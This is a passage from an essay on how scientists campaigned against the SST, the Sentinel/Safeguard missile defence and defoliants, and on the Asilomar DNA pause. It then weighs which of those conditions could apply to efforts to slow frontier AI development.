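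President Nixon ordered two reviews that year. A panel of officials reported that a very high percentage of people would find the booms intolerable, and outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the project. Nixon went ahead anyway and tried to keep the reports confidential.

William Shurcliff, who helped run a particle accelerator in Massachusetts, had already taken the issue to the public by founding the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with the biologist John Edsall in 1967. He worked on it most evenings and weekends, sending press releases to about 200 newspapers and addressing newsletters with a homemade machine. The league grew to some 4,000 members. Congress ended the supersonic transport (SST) program in 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it.

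In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman also considered the sonic boom the key to the opponents' victory. But Shurcliff also benefited from a growing environmental movement and from doubts that the aircraft would make money. Garwin helped by testifying to Congress against the SST, using only public sources. He compared himself to a lawyer who may serve several clients as long as he keeps each one's secrets from the others.

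The other major case was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, brought every former presidential science adviser and director of defence research to see President Johnson. These former officials all advised against building it, and only the serving director of defence research, John Foster, did not. Johnson approved a light version meant to stop Chinese missiles. Primack and von Hippel thought he mainly wanted to keep the Republicans from attacking him over the issue in the next election.

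Officials still wanted to have scientists on their side in public:

| Official | Public claim | The advisers' actual views |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, 1967 | Seven leading scientists opposed a heavy defence against Soviet missiles | Six of the seven also opposed the light system he was announcing |
| David Packard, deputy defence secretary, 1969 | He had talked to Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist outside the Pentagon | They had met by chance at an airport for about half an hour, and Panofsky thought the decision unwise |
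| John Foster, 1970 | A committee of scientists had reported that the equipment would do the job | Two members denied this, and one called the plan "spherically senseless" |
| William Magruder, SST director, 1970 | Scientific authorities saw no likelihood of significant harm to the environment | A government panel expected the noise and booms to be intolerable for many people |

The ABM claims were discredited because senators asked for names and some of the scientists were willing to testify. Most advisers kept quiet in such cases because they doubted that speaking out would work and feared losing their influence, which is Thomson's effectiveness trap. Some also believed that an elected president had the right to decide. Primack and von Hippel pointed out that silence can also weaken an adviser, because officials can more safely ignore private advice when Congress and the public don't know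 enough to hold them to account.

### Warheads in the suburbs

Johnson's light ABM system, Sentinel, used interceptors with nuclear warheads, and the army planned to put many of them near large cities. John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, read about a local site in his community newspaper in October 1968. *Stopping Sentinel*, another chapter by Primack and von Hippel, describes how Erskine and some colleagues spent two weeks studying the system before they contacted the press.

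When an officer refused for "security reasons" to say how far from Chicago the base could be, the physicists pointed out that anyone could work out the distance from the interceptor's publicized range. At one village meeting, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people opposed the nearest site. The army sent its own speakers around the county for about a month and then gave up. In March 1969 Nixon moved the sites away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard.

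The physicists had won with an argument that most of them thought secondary. They were more worried about an arms race than about a warhead exploding by accident, but the public was much more interested in the risk of an accident. The victory seemed hollow to many scientists because the government was still building the system elsewhere.

But the campaign had convinced Congress that it should make its own decisions about missile defence. The Senate approved Safeguard's first two sites in 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie, and a Senate committee refused several more over the next two years. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential adviser, began opposing the system publicly after the 1967 decision. He claimed in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* that the opposition had held the cost to a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion.

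Von Hippel worked at Argonne when the 1972 article came out, so he wasn't a neutral judge of the lab's physicists. Still, a Defense Department analysis also found that newspapers had begun turning against Sentinel when the Chicago protests started.

A more serious problem is that he and Primack studied issues that had become national debates, and when a president quietly follows confidential advice, there is often no debate to study. Eisenhower decided against an ABM system after consulting his scientific advisers, and Kennedy's advisers talked him out of one. Private advice therefore helped delay missile defence for about a decade, until Johnson's political position weakened. Von Hippel and Primack also admitted that they could just as easily have listed public protests by scientists that had little effect.

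The public campaign also depended on people who had been insiders. Hans Bethe, who had advised the government on weapons since the Second World War, got permission to use previously classified material in a talk against the ABM. A campaigner without his history could not have obtained that material, and might have struggled to get anyone to believe it. Bethe and Garwin turned their talks into a 1968 article in *Scientific American*, which probably did more than any other document to persuade other scientists.

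### Pugwash and the 1972 treaty

At Pugwash meetings, American scientists tried to explain to Soviet colleagues why a missile defence could be dangerous. A country that fears its missiles won't get through has a reason to build more of them. The Soviet Union described its system around Moscow as purely defensive. It had fewer than 100 interceptors, but the Pentagon used it as an excuse to develop thousands of additional warheads.

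In May 1972 the two governments agreed to have no more than 200 interceptors each, at two sites. Belfield credits an epistemic community with a key role in the treaty, and the political scientists Emanuel Adler and Matthew Evangelista have argued that scientists' contacts mattered. This is plausible because the treaty required Soviet leaders to accept limits on a defence they had called harmless, and Soviet scientists had heard the argument for such limits from the Americans.

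But Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, gave a simpler explanation of why the Americans signed. He told members of Congress that after three and a half years of trying, he had concluded they would never fund the full system. If so, the administration gave up very little. Scientists had also contributed to Congress's reluctance, but through suburban meetings and Senate hearings rather than Pugwash.

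The Nixon administration had also told senators that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip in the talks. If this was true, a complete victory in 1969 for the scientists who opposed Safeguard might have made the treaty harder to get.

### Biologists and their own experiments

Some biologists were in a similar position to the ABM's critics. In 1966 a laboratory working for the government found that 2,4,5-T, a common weedkiller, caused birth defects. According to von Hippel and Primack, officials kept sending the report back for further study for three and a half years, and it became public only as an indirect result of an investigation by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. During that time, American forces were using enormous quantities of the chemical in Vietnam. When a manufacturer blamed an impurity, researchers repeated the experiments in about six weeks and found that both the weedkiller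 and the impurity caused birth defects. Once this was public, the government banned the weedkiller's use in Vietnam and restricted it at home.

The wider programme of destroying forests and crops in South Vietnam ended after scientists returned from there with photographs and a detailed report. Biologists and ecologists had already been protesting for years. People finally listened once they were disgusted with the war as a whole, so the scientists' evidence may have mattered less than the timing.

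Molecular biologists faced a different kind of choice, because the danger came from experiments they wanted to do themselves. In 1974 they paused some work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, which became conditions for research funding. A biologist who needed a grant had a strong reason to follow the rules, even if she thought them excessive.

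This is the most successful case of researchers restraining their own field, but it had two limits. The people who set the precautions also wanted the research to continue, and grant conditions don't bind companies that pay for their own experiments. The second limit matters more for AI. Demis Hassabis signed the 2017 Asilomar principles on AI, but Google funded his company.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

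Congress could end the SST by refusing to fund it, and it restricted missile defence the same way. Investors and customers fund most frontier AI, so opponents need Congress to pass a law, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown. For a short time, the attorneys general who could delay OpenAI's restructuring had something closer to Congress's power over the SST.

AI companies also face stronger competition than the SST did. American officials had justified the SST partly by the threat from Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. But in 1969 one of Nixon's panels found that this threat wasn't materialising and doubted that Concorde would make money, so Congress could cancel the American aircraft without seeming to give up much. A lab that stops now would leave a very profitable market to its competitors. The 1972 treaty needed two governments to agree, whereas a limit on AI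 would need at least several American companies and probably China to agree.

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle for AI's critics than it was for Franck's group. Researchers can test the models that companies sell, much as the Argonne physicists used the published range of a missile. Employees can also resign and speak publicly, as Coxon did, if they are careful about confidential details. But outsiders can learn little about unreleased models unless a company lets them in.

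AI researchers are also more divided than the former presidential advisers were about missile defence. But the Argonne group disagreed about whether to build a light ABM system, and they could still campaign together because none of them saw any reason to put nuclear warheads in a city. AI researchers who disagree about superintelligence might similarly agree on a narrower demand, such as keeping models' reasoning monitorable, which both OpenAI and the safety researchers it fired support.

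Von Hippel and Primack thought outsiders did best when a danger threatened large numbers of people personally and the government could fix it cheaply. After scientists warned that an aircraft might crash into a stockpile of nerve gas near Denver's airport, the army eventually agreed to destroy the gas. Slowing frontier AI would cost companies far more, and most people don't feel personally threatened by a new model. They may object more strongly to a data centre near their homes. A company can respond as Nixon did with the missile sites, by building it somewhere else, without changing the models it trains there.
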